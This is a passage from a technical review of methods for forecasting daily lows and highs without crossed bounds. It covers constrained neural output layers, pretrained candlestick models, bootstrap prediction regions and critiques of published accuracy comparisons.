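| Interval multilayer perceptron | 1.40 (1.00, 1.48) | 2.23 (2.01, 2.19) | 0.76 (0.58, 1.08) | 16.9 (14.3, 18.5) |
| Network with penalty | 0.96 (0.94, 1.15) | 1.07 (1.12, 1.10) | 0.72 (0.55, 1.02) | 16.8 (11.8, 18.8) |

The network with the penalty had the lowest mean distance on three of the four data sets, but its lead was clear only in the non-linear simulation. On the mushroom data, it beat Giordani's method by 0.02, while the standard deviation between repetitions was 0.07 to 0.10.

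These results don't show whether the penalty works, because Yang and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout, did not try the same network without the penalty, and did not report how often any method's forecasts crossed. They leave the choice of λ to future research. A useful test would be to train the same network with several values of λ, including zero, and count the crossings on held-out data, especially on days with narrow ranges.

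The simulations would have been a weak test of whether a method keeps the low below the high. In the non-linear simulation, the half-range is at least 0.6 before noise, so sensible forecasts of it would stay well above zero. The published specification for the linear simulation adds so much noise to the half-range that the low would exceed the high in at least one in eight of the actual intervals. But that noise would also give every method an error of at least 1.6 in the low, and the best methods had errors of about 0.9, so the data probably had much less noise than the specification states.

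Yang and colleagues conclude that constraints can reduce accuracy, citing the poor results of Giordani's method and the interval multilayer perceptron. This evidence is weak. Giordani's method restricts the ranges less than the constrained centre and range method, which requires non-negative coefficients, yet it had twice the error in the linear simulation. Something other than the range restriction must explain the difference, perhaps the lasso limit or how Yang and colleagues tuned it.

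For the interval multilayer perceptron, the shared weights are a likely cause. In the linear simulation, the centre has a slope of 1. Applying the same slope to the half-range would give forecasts averaging 2, but the actual half-ranges average 1.4. The network's intervals do seem to have been too wide, since it had the highest coverage rate (0.80) but the second-worst mean distance.

### Output layers that cannot cross

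A network can also predict the low and a positive increment. If its two raw outputs are u₁ and u₂, the forecast is

L̂ = u₁, Û = u₁ + log(1 + exp(u₂))

The softplus function, log(1 + exp(u)), is positive for every u. It is 0.13 at −2, 0.69 at 0 and 2.13 at 2. The forecast is therefore valid for any weights and any new data, without a penalty or later correction. An exponential also works, but it is more sensitive to large outputs. At u₂ = 5, softplus gives a range of 5.0 and the exponential gives 148.

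Unlike a model of the log-range, this layer lets the forecaster train the network on the squared errors of the final low and high, so the network learns to forecast their means and avoids retransformation bias. However, softplus is almost flat when u₂ is very negative, so a network that starts with ranges close to zero may take a long time to widen them.

For a series between fixed limits, the network can have three outputs, one for each part of the composition described earlier. Softmax then turns these outputs into shares in the same way as the conversion back from additive log-ratios, so the forecast is always valid.

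### A test of valid output layers on twelve shares

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, tested output layers of this kind on candlestick data. They used about 30,000 daily observations of twelve shares from July 2016 to July 2026 and forecast nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, of the next day's open, high, low and close. They held out the last 15% of each share's data for testing.

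Each price's quantiles must rise from the 10% to the 90% level. The four prices must also be in order at every level. For example, because the high is never below the open, its 10% quantile cannot be below the open's. Yu and colleagues call a candle invalid if, at any level, the low is above the open or the close, or the high is below either of them. A candle can therefore be invalid even if its low is below its high.

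One output layer keeps the prices in order by first predicting the open and the close without constraints. It then adds the absolute value of a third output to the larger of the two to get the high, and subtracts the absolute value of a fourth from the smaller to get the low. A second layer starts from the median and adds or subtracts absolute values to get the other quantiles. A third layer combines both methods.

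The table compares these layers with an ordinary network. The quantile loss is an average over all prices and quantile levels, and lower is better. For the 90% quantile, for example, the loss is 0.9 times the gap between the actual price and the forecast when the price is above the forecast, and 0.1 times the gap when it is below.

| Output layer | Days with crossed quantiles | Days with an invalid candle | Quantile loss |
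|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 87.7% | 51.5% | 6.66 |
| Ordered quantiles | 0% | 22.0% | 6.96 |
| Ordered prices | 94.9% | 0% | 7.26 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 8.53 |

Building the order of the prices into the network raised the loss by 9%, and building in both orders raised it by 28%. Projecting the unconstrained forecasts after training removed every violation and reduced the loss to 6.56. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in the constrained layers because each quantile builds on the one before.

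The size of the increase is uncertain because the average mixes currencies. The London Stock Exchange Group, whose shares trade at about 7,000 pence, accounts for roughly two thirds of the unconstrained network's loss. The direction is more reliable because the significance test implies that the layer with both orders did worse than projection for at least eleven of the twelve shares.

The comparison also puts the valid layers at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues selected the best of 100 network configurations for each share using the unconstrained output, then loaded the trained weights into the new layers and retrained with the same settings. An output that had learned to predict the high now had to predict the distance from the open or close to the high. Starting from new weights and choosing the settings separately might have given better results. The test shows that changing the output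 layer of an existing network can reduce accuracy, but not that valid layers are less accurate in general.

### Recurrent and image-based networks

A gated recurrent network updates a memory in every period, using gates to control how much of the old memory it retains. *A Comparative Analysis of GRU and LSTM Networks* (2026) uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to forecast the daily low and high of the euro–dollar exchange rate. The GRU was more accurate, with a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.95 for the low compared with 0.75 for the LSTM. The abstract does not mention any constraint to keep the low below the high or any check for forecasts in which they cross.

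A Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.95 is also less impressive than it looks. The measure is one minus the ratio of the forecast's squared errors to those from always predicting the series' average, so it makes forecasts of drifting prices look too good, as the interval average relative variance does. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 cents and the level has a standard deviation of 3 cents, the naive forecast scores 1 − (0.5/3)², or about 0.97.

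Maté and Jiménez (2021), in *Forecasting exchange rates with the iMLP*, applied the interval multilayer perceptron to the same kind of data. The network uses absolute weights to keep the lower bound from exceeding the upper bound.

Tian and colleagues use a deep network designed for images. They convert stretches of the centre and half-range series into pictures by four methods, train the network to identify which method produced each picture, and then use its internal features as predictors in ordinary regression models. They report clear gains in accuracy for the S&P 500, but they don't constrain the half-range forecasts to be positive. In one of their simulations, the half-range is always between 30 and 50, so a negative forecast would be almost impossible.

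### Pretrained models

A pretrained model learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, *Kronos*, on more than 12 billion candlesticks from 45 exchanges. It compresses each candlestick, including trading volume and turnover, into a 20-bit code. It then predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next word, and a decoder converts the code back into prices. The training losses reward accurate reconstruction and prediction but contain no term for the order of the prices.

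Yu and colleagues tested the forecasts of Kronos and seven general-purpose models on their twelve shares. The table lists the models by quantile loss, lowest first.

| Model | How it receives the four prices | Days with an invalid candle | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronos | Together | 2.5% | 6.55 |
| TabPFN | One at a time, with the others as extra inputs | 63.2% | 6.90 |
| Chronos-2 | Together | 46.3% | 7.71 |
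| Chronos | Separately | 83.1% | 7.79 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | One at a time, with the others as extra inputs | 62.5% | 8.01 |
| Time-MoE | Separately | 76.1% | 8.02 |
| Moirai | Together | 69.0% | 8.15 |
| TimesFM | Separately | 52.7% | 8.37 |

In these results, more accurate models do not reliably produce fewer invalid candles. TabPFN is the most accurate general-purpose model but produces invalid candles on more days than TimesFM, the least accurate. Chronos and Chronos-2 have almost the same loss, but one produces an invalid candle on 83% of days and the other on 46%. Moirai receives the prices together but still puts them out of order on 69% of days.

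These rates are high partly because a day counts if it has a violation at any of the nine levels. The gaps between correct quantiles can also be small. Suppose tomorrow's open is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 0.8, and the high is normal with mean 101 and standard deviation 1.3. Their medians are 1 apart, but their 10% quantiles, 98.97 and 99.33, are only 0.36 apart. A small error in either forecast can reverse the order of these quantiles.

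Kronos's 2.5% describes quantiles that Yu and colleagues calculated from simulated paths, so it isn't the share of simulated candles that are invalid. If every simulated candle were valid, the quantiles would be too, so Kronos must produce some invalid candles. But the quantiles can be in order even when some candles are invalid, for example if the high is below the open in a few simulations and well above it in the rest. A forecaster who uses the simulated paths directly should check each candle.

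Zhang and Li (2026), in *KiT*, also point out that Kronos's decoder can produce impossible candles. Their own pretrained model enforces the order. For each period it generates the change from the previous close to the open, the change from the open to the close, and two "shadows":

upper shadow = log[high/max(open, close)]

lower shadow = log[min(open, close)/low]

The model can generate negative shadows, but the software sets them to zero before converting them to prices. With an open of 101 and a close of 103, an upper shadow of 0.01 gives a high of 104.04, while one of −0.002 becomes zero and gives a high of 103. Every simulated candle is therefore valid, as is the average of several. Unlike the logits in the four-part transformation, the shadows remain defined when a share closes at its high, so such days need no random adjustment.

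Raising negative shadows to zero is a form of clipping, so it can produce too many closes exactly at the high or low. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the share of zero shadows in the simulations with the share in past data.

Zhang and Li trained KiT on American and Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, at intervals from one minute to one day, and tested it on data from January to April 2026. They ranked the instruments by forecast and by outcome and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For returns, the average correlation was 0.057 for KiT and 0.052 for a version of Kronos that they trained further on their own data. For volatility, it was 0.66 for KiT, 0.50 for that version of Kronos, and 0.53 for Sundial, the best of the other models. However, they calculated returns and volatility from closing prices alone, so these scores do not measure how accurately KiT forecasts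 the low and the high.

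## Prediction regions for the future low and high

Suppose that the forecast for tomorrow is a low of 18 degrees and a high of 20. A prediction region for the pair shows which lows can occur with which highs, while a separate 95% prediction interval for each does not.

### What goes wrong with separate limits

If each forecast has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the 95% intervals are 16.0 to 20.0 for the low and 18.0 to 22.0 for the high. The rectangle they form includes impossible pairs, such as a low of 19.5 with a high of 18.5. If the errors are independent, the rectangle contains the actual pair only about 90% of the time (0.95²).

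A Bonferroni rectangle raises the coverage to at least 95% by using a 97.5% interval for both the low and the high. Each interval misses 2.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. But the sides widen to 15.8–20.2 for the low and 17.8–22.2 for the high, and crossed pairs, in which the low exceeds the high, now fill 15% of the area. The rectangle would exclude all crossed pairs only if the forecast high were at least 4.5 degrees above the forecast low.

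The rectangle also doesn't account for the correlation between the errors in the low and the high. One of its corners is a low of 15.8 with a high of 22.2, a range of 6.4 degrees. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, as they did for the FTSE 100, the error in the range has a standard deviation of 0.68 degrees. The range at this corner is then more than six standard deviations above the forecast of 2 degrees.

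### Simulating future pairs

Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues build their regions from simulated futures. They fit a VAR to the centre and log-range, which keeps every simulated range positive, and then use a bootstrap:

1. Fit the VAR by least squares and keep each day's pair of residuals, one for the centre and one for the log-range. Subtract their averages and scale them up slightly, because fitting makes residuals smaller than the true errors.
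2. Create an artificial history. Start from the first few actual values, apply the fitted equations and add a randomly drawn pair of residuals each day. Refit the VAR to this history.
3. Starting from the last few actual values, simulate the future centre and log-range with the refitted equations and newly drawn pairs of residuals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 2,000 times.

Drawing the residuals in pairs preserves the link between errors in the centre and errors in the log-range, and refitting the VAR accounts for uncertainty in its coefficients. The method doesn't assume normal errors.

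The forecaster then converts each simulated centre and log-range to a low and a high. Suppose the equations for a share index give a centre return of 0.1% and a log-range of 0, and the drawn residuals are −0.7 and 0.4. The simulated centre is then −0.6% and the range is exp(0.4) = 1.49 percentage points. Subtracting and adding half the range gives a low of −1.35% and a high of 0.15%.

### Ellipses, rectangles and hulls

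The normal ellipse is the simplest region for the centre and log-range. If the two errors are uncorrelated, it contains every pair for which

(centre error/s_C)² + (log-range error/s_r)² ≤ 5.99

Here s_C and s_r are the standard deviations of the errors, and 5.99 is the 95% quantile of a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. A correlation between the errors tilts the ellipse. The bootstrap ellipse uses the mean, variances and correlation of the simulated pairs, and replaces 5.99 with the value that puts 95% of those pairs inside the ellipse.

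Bonferroni rectangles for the centre and log-range can use normal or bootstrap quantiles. A modified version slants the rectangle to follow the correlation between the two errors. The published formula adds p times the centre to the log-range limits, where p is the slope linking the errors, but p should multiply the centre's distance from its forecast. This error hardly matters for returns, whose forecast centre is near zero. For a temperature centre of 16 degrees and a slope of −0.05, however, the formula would lower the log-range limits by 0.8, cutting the corresponding range limits by more than half.

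Tukey's convex hull makes no assumption about shape. The forecaster draws the smallest convex polygon around all the simulated pairs, removes the pairs on its boundary and draws a new polygon around the rest. The forecaster repeats this peeling until the polygon contains about 95% of the original pairs.

The analytical region is derived by assuming normal errors in the centre C and the log of the range R. The density of a low–high pair is then the normal density at (C, log R) divided by R. The region contains all pairs whose density is above a cut-off chosen by simulation to give 95% coverage. If the model is right, no smaller region has the same coverage.

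| Region | Can it include crossed pairs? |
|---|---|
| Rectangle from separate limits for the low and high | Yes |
| Ellipse around simulated lows and highs | Yes |
| Convex hull of simulated lows and highs | No |
| Analytical region | No |
| Any region for the centre and log-range, converted to lows and highs | No |

Every point in the convex hull is a valid pair, with the low no greater than the high, because the hull's corners are valid simulated pairs and the set of valid pairs is convex. The same argument applies to fixed limits. If every simulated humidity interval lies between 0 and 100%, as it does with log-ratios, so does every interval in the hull.

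Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues avoid rectangular regions for the low and high because these could contain crossed pairs, in which the low exceeds the high. The bootstrap ellipse they draw instead can also contain such pairs. If the simulated ranges have mean m and standard deviation s, the ellipse extends down to a range of about m − 2.45s, which is negative when s is more than 41% of m. Based on the figures they report for the S&P 500, s is about 47% of m.

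The boundary of a region for the centre and log-range can be converted directly to lows and highs, though they draw this new ellipse because they think it cannot. Each centre and log-range corresponds to exactly one valid low and high, so a pair is inside the original region exactly when the converted pair is inside the converted region. The converted region therefore has the same coverage and contains no pair whose low is above its high.

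### Why converting each future avoids bias

Retransformation bias arises when a forecaster averages log-ranges and then exponentiates the result. If the forecaster instead exponentiates each simulated log-range before averaging, the average range needs no correction. For example, simulated log-ranges of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 convert to ranges that average 2.87, but exponentiating the average log-range gives only 2.72.

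The average of the simulated pairs is a better central point forecast than the centroid of the region, which Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues suggest. The centroid treats every point in the region as equally likely, so it gives too much weight to rare, wide intervals. If the log-range error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, the centroid of the converted 95% ellipse has a range 39% above the median, while the mean range is 8% above it.

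### Scores for regions

A region should contain the actual pair as often as stated, and it should be small. Golestaneh, Pinson and colleagues (2017), in *Ellipsoidal Prediction Regions for Multivariate Uncertainty Characterization*, proposed a score that combines the two aims. For a 95% region in two dimensions, this coverage-volume score is

|average of (I − 0.95) × √A|

where I is 1 if the region contains the actual pair and 0 if not, and A is the region's area that day. Lower is better. If the area is constant, the score is √A times the gap between actual and stated coverage. A region with √A = 2 and 93% coverage scores 0.04.

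The weakness of this score is that a region's size affects it only when the coverage differs from 95%. A region of constant area with exactly 95% coverage scores zero, however large it is.

Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues introduced the outlier distance, which is the average distance from a central point in the region to the low-high pairs that fall outside it. They use it to measure risk, since a forecaster prefers small misses. It is useful only for comparing regions with similar coverage, because enlarging a region brings the smallest misses inside and leaves the largest ones out, which usually raises the average.

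Another of their measures uses 100 directions. For each day, it multiplies the region's average width across these directions by the average distance that the actual pair lies outside the region's edges, counting zero in directions where the pair is within them. A region large enough to contain every outcome would get a perfect score of zero. Coverage and average area, reported together, are easier to interpret than any of these measures.

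### Coverage with 50 observations

Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues tested the regions on 500 simulated series of 50 observations each, generated from a four-lag VAR that imitated S&P 500 intervals. The errors in the centre were skewed with heavy tails, and those in the log-range were normal. For each series, they checked a 95% region against 1,000 simulated values of the next observation.

The normal ellipse covered only 85.1% of the centre and log-range values, and the bootstrap ellipse covered 93.5%. Bonferroni rectangles had similar coverage, at 86.1% for the normal version and 93.7% for the bootstrap. The table shows the results for lows and highs.

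| Region | Coverage | Average √area | Coverage-volume score | Outlier distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 85.1% | 2.08 | 0.194 | 1.93 |
| Bootstrap ellipse | 93.6% | 2.95 | 0.099 | 2.68 |
| Tukey's hull | 91.4% | 2.71 | 0.117 | 2.20 |

The analytical region has the lowest outlier distance mainly because it misses so many ordinary pairs.

The small sample, rather than the shape of the errors, causes most of the shortfall in the coverage of the normal regions. Each equation has nine coefficients and only 46 usable observations. Without a correction for this, the estimated error variance averages about 80% of the true one (37/46). Errors in the estimated coefficients also add about 20% to the variance of the forecast errors. The true forecast error variance is then about 1.5 times the variance used to draw the ellipse, which lowers the coverage to 1 − exp(−5.99/(2 × 1.49)), or about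 87%, even if the errors are normal.

The same calculation gives 93.5% for 200 observations and 94.7% for 1,000. In the 2018 working paper, Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues simulated both sample sizes with normal errors. The normal ellipse covered 93.2% and 94.7%, and the bootstrap ellipse covered 94.7% and 94.9%. With 1,000 observations and heavy-tailed errors in the centre, the normal ellipse still covered 94.1%. The bootstrap therefore helps most when the history is short compared with the number of coefficients.

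The hull covered about 94% of the values even with 1,000 observations, probably because the peeling measures coverage on the same simulated pairs that define the polygon, so new pairs fall outside slightly more often. More simulations should reduce this gap.

### The test on the S&P 500

The real data were daily low and high returns of the S&P 500, measured from the previous close. Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues fitted a VAR with six lags to 2,014 days from 2009 to 2016, then made one-day-ahead 95% prediction regions for the 327 trading days from January 2017 to 20 April 2018. Tests on the fitted model clearly rejected the assumption that its errors were normal.

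| Region | Coverage | Days missed | Average √area | Coverage-volume score | Outlier distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 93.6% | 21 | 1.81 | 0.032 | 1.68 |
| Bootstrap ellipse | 96.0% | 13 | 2.21 | 0.021 | 1.67 |
| Tukey's hull | 94.5% | 18 | 2.05 | 0.025 | 1.31 |

The coverage figures are too close to support the conclusion by Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues that the analytical region covers too little to be reliable and that the hull is best for lows and highs. A correct 95% region would miss about 16 of 327 days on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the misses are independent, so all three results are consistent with correct coverage. The analytical region missed only three more days than the hull, and its average area was about a fifth smaller.

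The hull also shows how the coverage-volume score can mislead. The hull had coverage closer to 95% and a smaller area than the bootstrap ellipse, but its score was worse. Its misses fell on days when its region was larger than usual, and the score gives those misses more weight.

The converted bootstrap ellipse looks better than the one drawn directly around the lows and highs. Its coverage for the centre and range was also 96.0%, with an average √area of 2.01. Converting a centre and range to a low and high does not change areas, so the converted ellipse would cover the same share of low–high pairs with about 17% less area than the direct ellipse and would contain no crossed pairs.

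Gonzalez-Rivera and colleagues also used the regions to trade. Their rule records a buy signal when the opening return is closer to the low than to the high in most of the simulated pairs inside the region. It buys after a set number of such days in a row, and sells after the same number of opposite signals. The average annualized return per trade was higher than with a similar rule based on point forecasts in 7 of 12 settings for the bootstrap ellipse and in 4 of 12 for the hull. This is weak evidence for the value of regions. The opening return is closer to the low exactly when it is below the centre of the interval, so the width of the simulated intervals does not affect the signal.

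### Regions sized from past errors

A forecaster can also choose the size of an ellipse from past forecasts. For electricity prices, wind power and solar power, Golestaneh and colleagues replaced the chi-square value with one that minimized their score on historical data. For pairs of consecutive hours in later data, the score summed over 19 coverage levels fell from 0.91 to 0.12 for prices, 1.48 to 1.02 for wind and 1.75 to 0.57 for solar.

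These ellipses were for pairs of hours rather than lows and highs, but they raise a similar problem. Wind and solar output must lie between zero and the plant's capacity, and some of the ellipses extended beyond those limits. Golestaneh and colleagues count only the area within the limits. They estimate it by drawing random points and finding the share that falls inside the ellipse. A forecaster can likewise cut off the part of an ellipse for lows and highs where the low exceeds the high. This makes the region smaller without changing its coverage, because no actual pair can fall in the part removed.

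Conformal prediction determines the size of a region from errors on data held back from fitting, without assuming a particular error distribution. *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with* (2025) applies it to values known only to lie in an interval, such as incomes that a survey records in brackets. The paper's method produces a set for one unknown number rather than a region for a pair. However, the score it uses to determine the set's size is negative when the set contains the whole observed interval and positive otherwise, so the score could also apply to daily lows and highs.

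The forecaster would then get a statement such as "the whole day will stay between 14 and 23 degrees". In the plane of lows and highs, this is the triangle where 14 ≤ L ≤ U ≤ 23, which contains no crossed pairs. This region suits a user who cares only about the extremes, but it includes days with almost no range, which a hull would usually exclude. Standard conformal guarantees assume that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Temperatures and prices violate it, so the forecaster should check the coverage on later data.

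## What direct comparisons show about the cost of constraints

Keeping forecasts within their limits can raise or lower their accuracy. To measure the effect, a forecaster has to compare two versions of one model that differ only in the constraint, which few published studies do.

### What a fair test requires

Isolating the effect of a constraint requires comparing the same model with and without it, using the same data and predictors. The candlestick test compared a model of transformed prices only with the naive forecast, and the test of the penalized network did not include the same network without its penalty, so neither test isolates the constraint's effect.

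The test should also report how often the unconstrained version breaks the limits, and by how much. If it never does, the constraint has no violations to correct, and any change in accuracy is a side effect.

Accuracy has to be measured on periods that the forecaster did not use for estimation. On the estimation data, restricting a least-squares model can never lower its squared error, because the restricted model's coefficients were also available to the unrestricted fit. A comparison on that data therefore cannot show any gain in accuracy from the restriction, even if it improves forecasts.

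Unconstrained forecasts should be scored again after a simple repair, since a forecaster who leaves out the constraint can still swap or project crossed bounds. It also helps to score the days with violations separately. If 1% of forecasts cross, the errors on those days are otherwise typical, and the constraint halves their squared error, the total falls by only about 0.5%, which is too little for most tests to detect.

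### Seven models on simulated intervals and beef prices

*Interval-valued time series models* compares its hidden-draws model with six others: the centre and range method, its constrained version, a VAR on the bounds, the two truncated models of Gonzalez-Rivera and Lin, and Teles and Brito's space-time model. The hidden-draws model generated the simulated data, which are 1,000 series of 200 intervals each. The table gives root mean squared errors, in percentage points for beef.

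| Model | Simulated, low | Simulated, high | Beef, low | Beef, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and range | 6.47 | 6.71 | 3.52 | 2.97 |
| Constrained centre and range | 7.13 | 7.37 | 3.52 | 2.97 |
| VAR | 6.43 | 6.67 | 3.34 | 2.77 |
| Truncated, two-step | 6.42 | 6.66 | 3.33 | 2.77 |
| Truncated, modified two-step | 6.43 | 6.67 | 3.34 | 2.77 |
| Space-time | 6.93 | 6.99 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| Hidden draws | 5.18 | 5.23 | 3.32 | 2.82 |

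All these figures measure fit to the data used in estimation, and the paper does not report how often any model's bounds crossed.

The truncated models match the VAR because the order constraint does not bind. The beef ranges average 10.2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 3.9, so a normal distribution with these values would put only about 0.5% of ranges below zero. The two-step model's tiny advantage is not evidence for truncation, because adding a correction term to the VAR cannot worsen the fit to the estimation data.

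For beef, the two centre-and-range models are identical because the unrestricted half-range coefficients were already non-negative. The VAR's combined squared error is 11% lower than theirs. Its four extra predictors in each equation would lower the squared error by only about 0.4% with 950 observations if they were useless. The past range therefore seems to help predict the centre, or the past centre seems to help predict the range, and the separate equations leave this out.

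On the simulated data, requiring non-negative coefficients raised the error by 10% for each bound and the combined squared error by 21%. Both versions use the same equation for the centre, so the whole increase comes from the range. In the process that generated the data, a wide interval lowers volatility two periods later. Modelling that effect requires a negative coefficient, which the restriction rules out, as in the earlier example with a negative slope.

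The coefficients did not need to be restricted to keep the lower bound below the upper bound. With the published coefficients, the simulated range is typically about 60, roughly nine times the error in either bound. Truncation, which also guarantees the order, did not reduce accuracy on the same data. The loss of accuracy therefore came from restricting the coefficients, not from requiring valid intervals.

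The paper describes both centre-and-range models as the worst performers overall, but on the simulated data this is true only of the constrained version. The unrestricted version is within 1% of the VAR and beats the space-time model, probably because the simulated centre depends on past centres and not on past ranges. The hidden-draws model is clearly best on data simulated from it, but not on the beef data.

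### Sparse interval regression for oil prices

Bao and colleagues tested their models on later data. Their method extends the autoregressive conditional interval model to many predictors. It chooses the coefficients θⱼ that minimize the sum of D_K² plus a penalty:

λ × Σ wⱼ|θⱼ|, with wⱼ = 1/|initial estimate of θⱼ|^γ

The initial estimates come from the same model without the penalty. A predictor with a small initial coefficient gets a large penalty weight, so the method often drops it. Statisticians call this the adaptive lasso. The model uses extended intervals, so it does not require the low to stay below the high.

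The data are the logarithms of the lowest and highest daily closing prices of West Texas Intermediate futures in each month from 2006 to 2019. The eleven explanatory variables include share prices, the copper price, interest rates, and American oil production and stocks. In one test, Bao and colleagues estimated each model on a moving window of 60 months and made 108 one-month forecasts, starting in 2011. In another, they used 120 months and made 48 forecasts, starting in 2016. The table gives root mean squared errors multiplied by 100, which are roughly percentages of the price.

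| Model | Centre, 60 months | Half-range, 60 months | Centre, 120 months | Half-range, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse interval model | 4.26 | 1.85 | 3.38 | 1.54 |
| Interval model without penalty | 5.36 | 2.19 | 5.01 | 2.08 |
| Centre and range | 6.28 | 3.17 | 5.00 | 2.79 |
| Constrained centre and range | 6.28 | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.65 |
| Separate equations for the bounds | 5.73 | 3.05 | 4.83 | 2.15 |
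| Random forests for the bounds | 11.69 | 2.32 | 10.59 | 2.50 |
| Neural networks for the bounds | 10.73 | 8.96 | 9.66 | 7.37 |

The two centre-and-range models come close to a fair test, because they use the same predictors and differ only in the restriction. Requiring non-negative coefficients lowered the half-range error by 8% with 60 months of data and by 5% with 120, the opposite of the result for simulated intervals. A likely reason is that the unrestricted equation has at least twelve coefficients fitted to only 60 observations, so some of the negative estimates are probably noise, and setting them to zero reduces the error.

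The test still lacks violation rates. The restriction may not have guaranteed valid forecasts, because Bao and colleagues' stationarity tests suggest that they modelled changes in the variables, and the range of a change can be negative.

The sparse model had the lowest error in every column. Most of its advantage for the centre seems to come from selecting predictors. The penalty cut the centre error by 21% with 60 months of data and by 33% with 120. Without the penalty, the interval model with 120 months of data forecast the centre no better than separate equations did, though it still forecast the half-range better. Bao and colleagues did not apply the adaptive lasso to separate equations for the centre and range, which would have shown how much the interval treatment adds.

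Their printed equations also allow predictors from the same month as the oil price. If the test used those values, the errors measure how well each model explains a month's oil prices using data from other markets that month, and a real forecast would be less accurate.

Crossings may have affected some of the published errors. The average squared error of the two bounds should equal the squared centre error plus the squared half-range error. This holds, apart from rounding, for the interval and centre-and-range models. For the neural networks, the average for the bounds is 18% too high with 60 months and 13% too high with 120. For the separate equations with 60 months, it is 5% too high. Treating the width of a crossed forecast as positive would produce a gap in this direction because it understates the half-range error. All three gaps occur in models that forecast each bound separately,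 so crossings are a plausible explanation, but the table could also contain an error.

### Repairing the same forecasts

Yu and colleagues' test of projection on twelve shares meets most of the requirements. They scored the same forecasts before and after projection, on held-out days, and counted the violations. Projection improved their own network's forecasts and also reduced the quantile loss of the pretrained models, by amounts ranging from almost nothing for Kronos to 2.2% for TimesFM 2.5 (from 8.01 to 7.83). Moirai's candles were often invalid, but its loss fell by only 0.4%, so most of its violations were probably small.

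Projection can never increase quantile loss. The direction of the consistent improvement that Yu and colleagues call surprising was therefore certain in advance, and the data show only its size. Suppose that the forecast high is below the forecast open by a gap g. The actual high is at least the actual open, so the error in the open (forecast minus actual) exceeds the error in the high by at least g. Projection lowers the first error by g/2 and raises the second by g/2, which brings them closer together without changing their sum. This cannot raise the total loss because quantile loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies below the graph. A similar argument covers all four prices and the order of the quantiles.

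The guarantee applies to the total over all prices and quantiles, so a point forecast can still get slightly worse. For example, the mean absolute error for Volkswagen rose from 1.12 to 1.13 euros. The choice of repair hardly affected accuracy. Sorting the prices and quantiles gave the same average loss as projection, although it changed the forecasts by 1.60 price units on average, compared with 0.91 for projection.

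### A penalty and a transformation for cryptocurrencies

Taheri, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoL*, report errors and violations side by side for sixteen cryptocurrencies. They trained networks on 90% of about 15.5 million candlesticks and tested them on the rest. Before forecasting, they normalized each price series by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation, and they reversed this afterwards. Their penalty adds up the amounts by which the four forecast prices are out of order.

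The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty on 30-minute data. Each of the four prices is normalized separately, and the training loss uses the normalized prices.

| Network | Steps ahead | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Violation without penalty | Violation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE | 5 | 45.45 | 45.90 | 0.011 | 0.000001 |
| Time-MoE | 15 | 72.48 | 72.64 | 0.12 | 0.0000005 |
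| Timer-XL | 5 | 36.04 | 34.77 | 0.003 | 0.000002 |
| Timer-XL | 15 | 55.10 | 54.04 | 0.026 | 0.0019 |

The penalty almost eliminated the violations and changed the mean absolute error by between −4% and +1%. When the four prices shared one normalization, the error rose by 1% to 2% in all four cases, and the violations fell by a factor of between 5 and 260. It is therefore plausible that the constraints reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. But the figures with and without the penalty come from separate sets of experiments, which may differ in other settings. The violation measure also appears to average the breaches in dollars, so Bitcoin dominates it, and it does not show how many candlesticks were invalid.

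Taheri and colleagues also tried the four-part transformation for candlestick data. It produced no violations, but its errors were between 6 and 95 times those of the penalized networks with separate normalization. They blame the rigid constraint for these much larger errors. The transformation cannot by itself explain errors of this size, because a network can still make the naive forecast: repeating the last candlestick's four transformed values reproduces that candlestick exactly.

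A failure in training or scaling is more likely. Timer-XL's error with the transformation was 3,308 at 5 steps ahead but 1,286 at 15 steps, although prices further ahead should be harder to predict. Missing normalization is one possible cause, since the same networks had errors above 8,000 on 30-minute data when Taheri and colleagues gave them raw prices. A fair test would normalize the transformed series too.

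### Weather, energy and unemployment

In several applications, the researchers changed the model and the constraint together. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the neural network that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs operationally. The old version could forecast negative rainfall, which the centre clipped to zero afterwards. The new version replaces negative values with zero during training as well. To forecast convective rain, the part of the total that comes from rising warm air, it predicts a share between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by total rainfall, so convective rain cannot exceed the total.

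Limiting the output during training can prevent errors that clipping afterwards can't remove. If the network's raw output for a dry day is −0.3 mm, the limited forecast is zero and so is the training error. Without the limit, the network has to learn to output exactly zero, and small positive errors remain as false drizzle after clipping. The old version did forecast too much light rain, and the new one largely corrects this.

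Moldovan and colleagues credit the constraints with a substantial improvement in rainfall forecasts, but they also extended the training data, changed the training schedule and added new variables. Training the new version without the limits and then clipping its forecasts would separate the effect of the constraints from that of the other changes. Tian and colleagues' share-index forecasts have the same problem, because they combine a switch to the centre and half-range with new image-based predictors.

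For solar power, *Outperforming Self-Attention Mechanisms in Solar Irradiance Forecasting via Physics-Guided Neural Networks* (2026) reports that none of the forecasts it tested exceeded the sunlight possible under a clear sky. The network's physics-based inputs guide it towards this limit but do not enforce it, so forecasts on new data could still exceed the limit.

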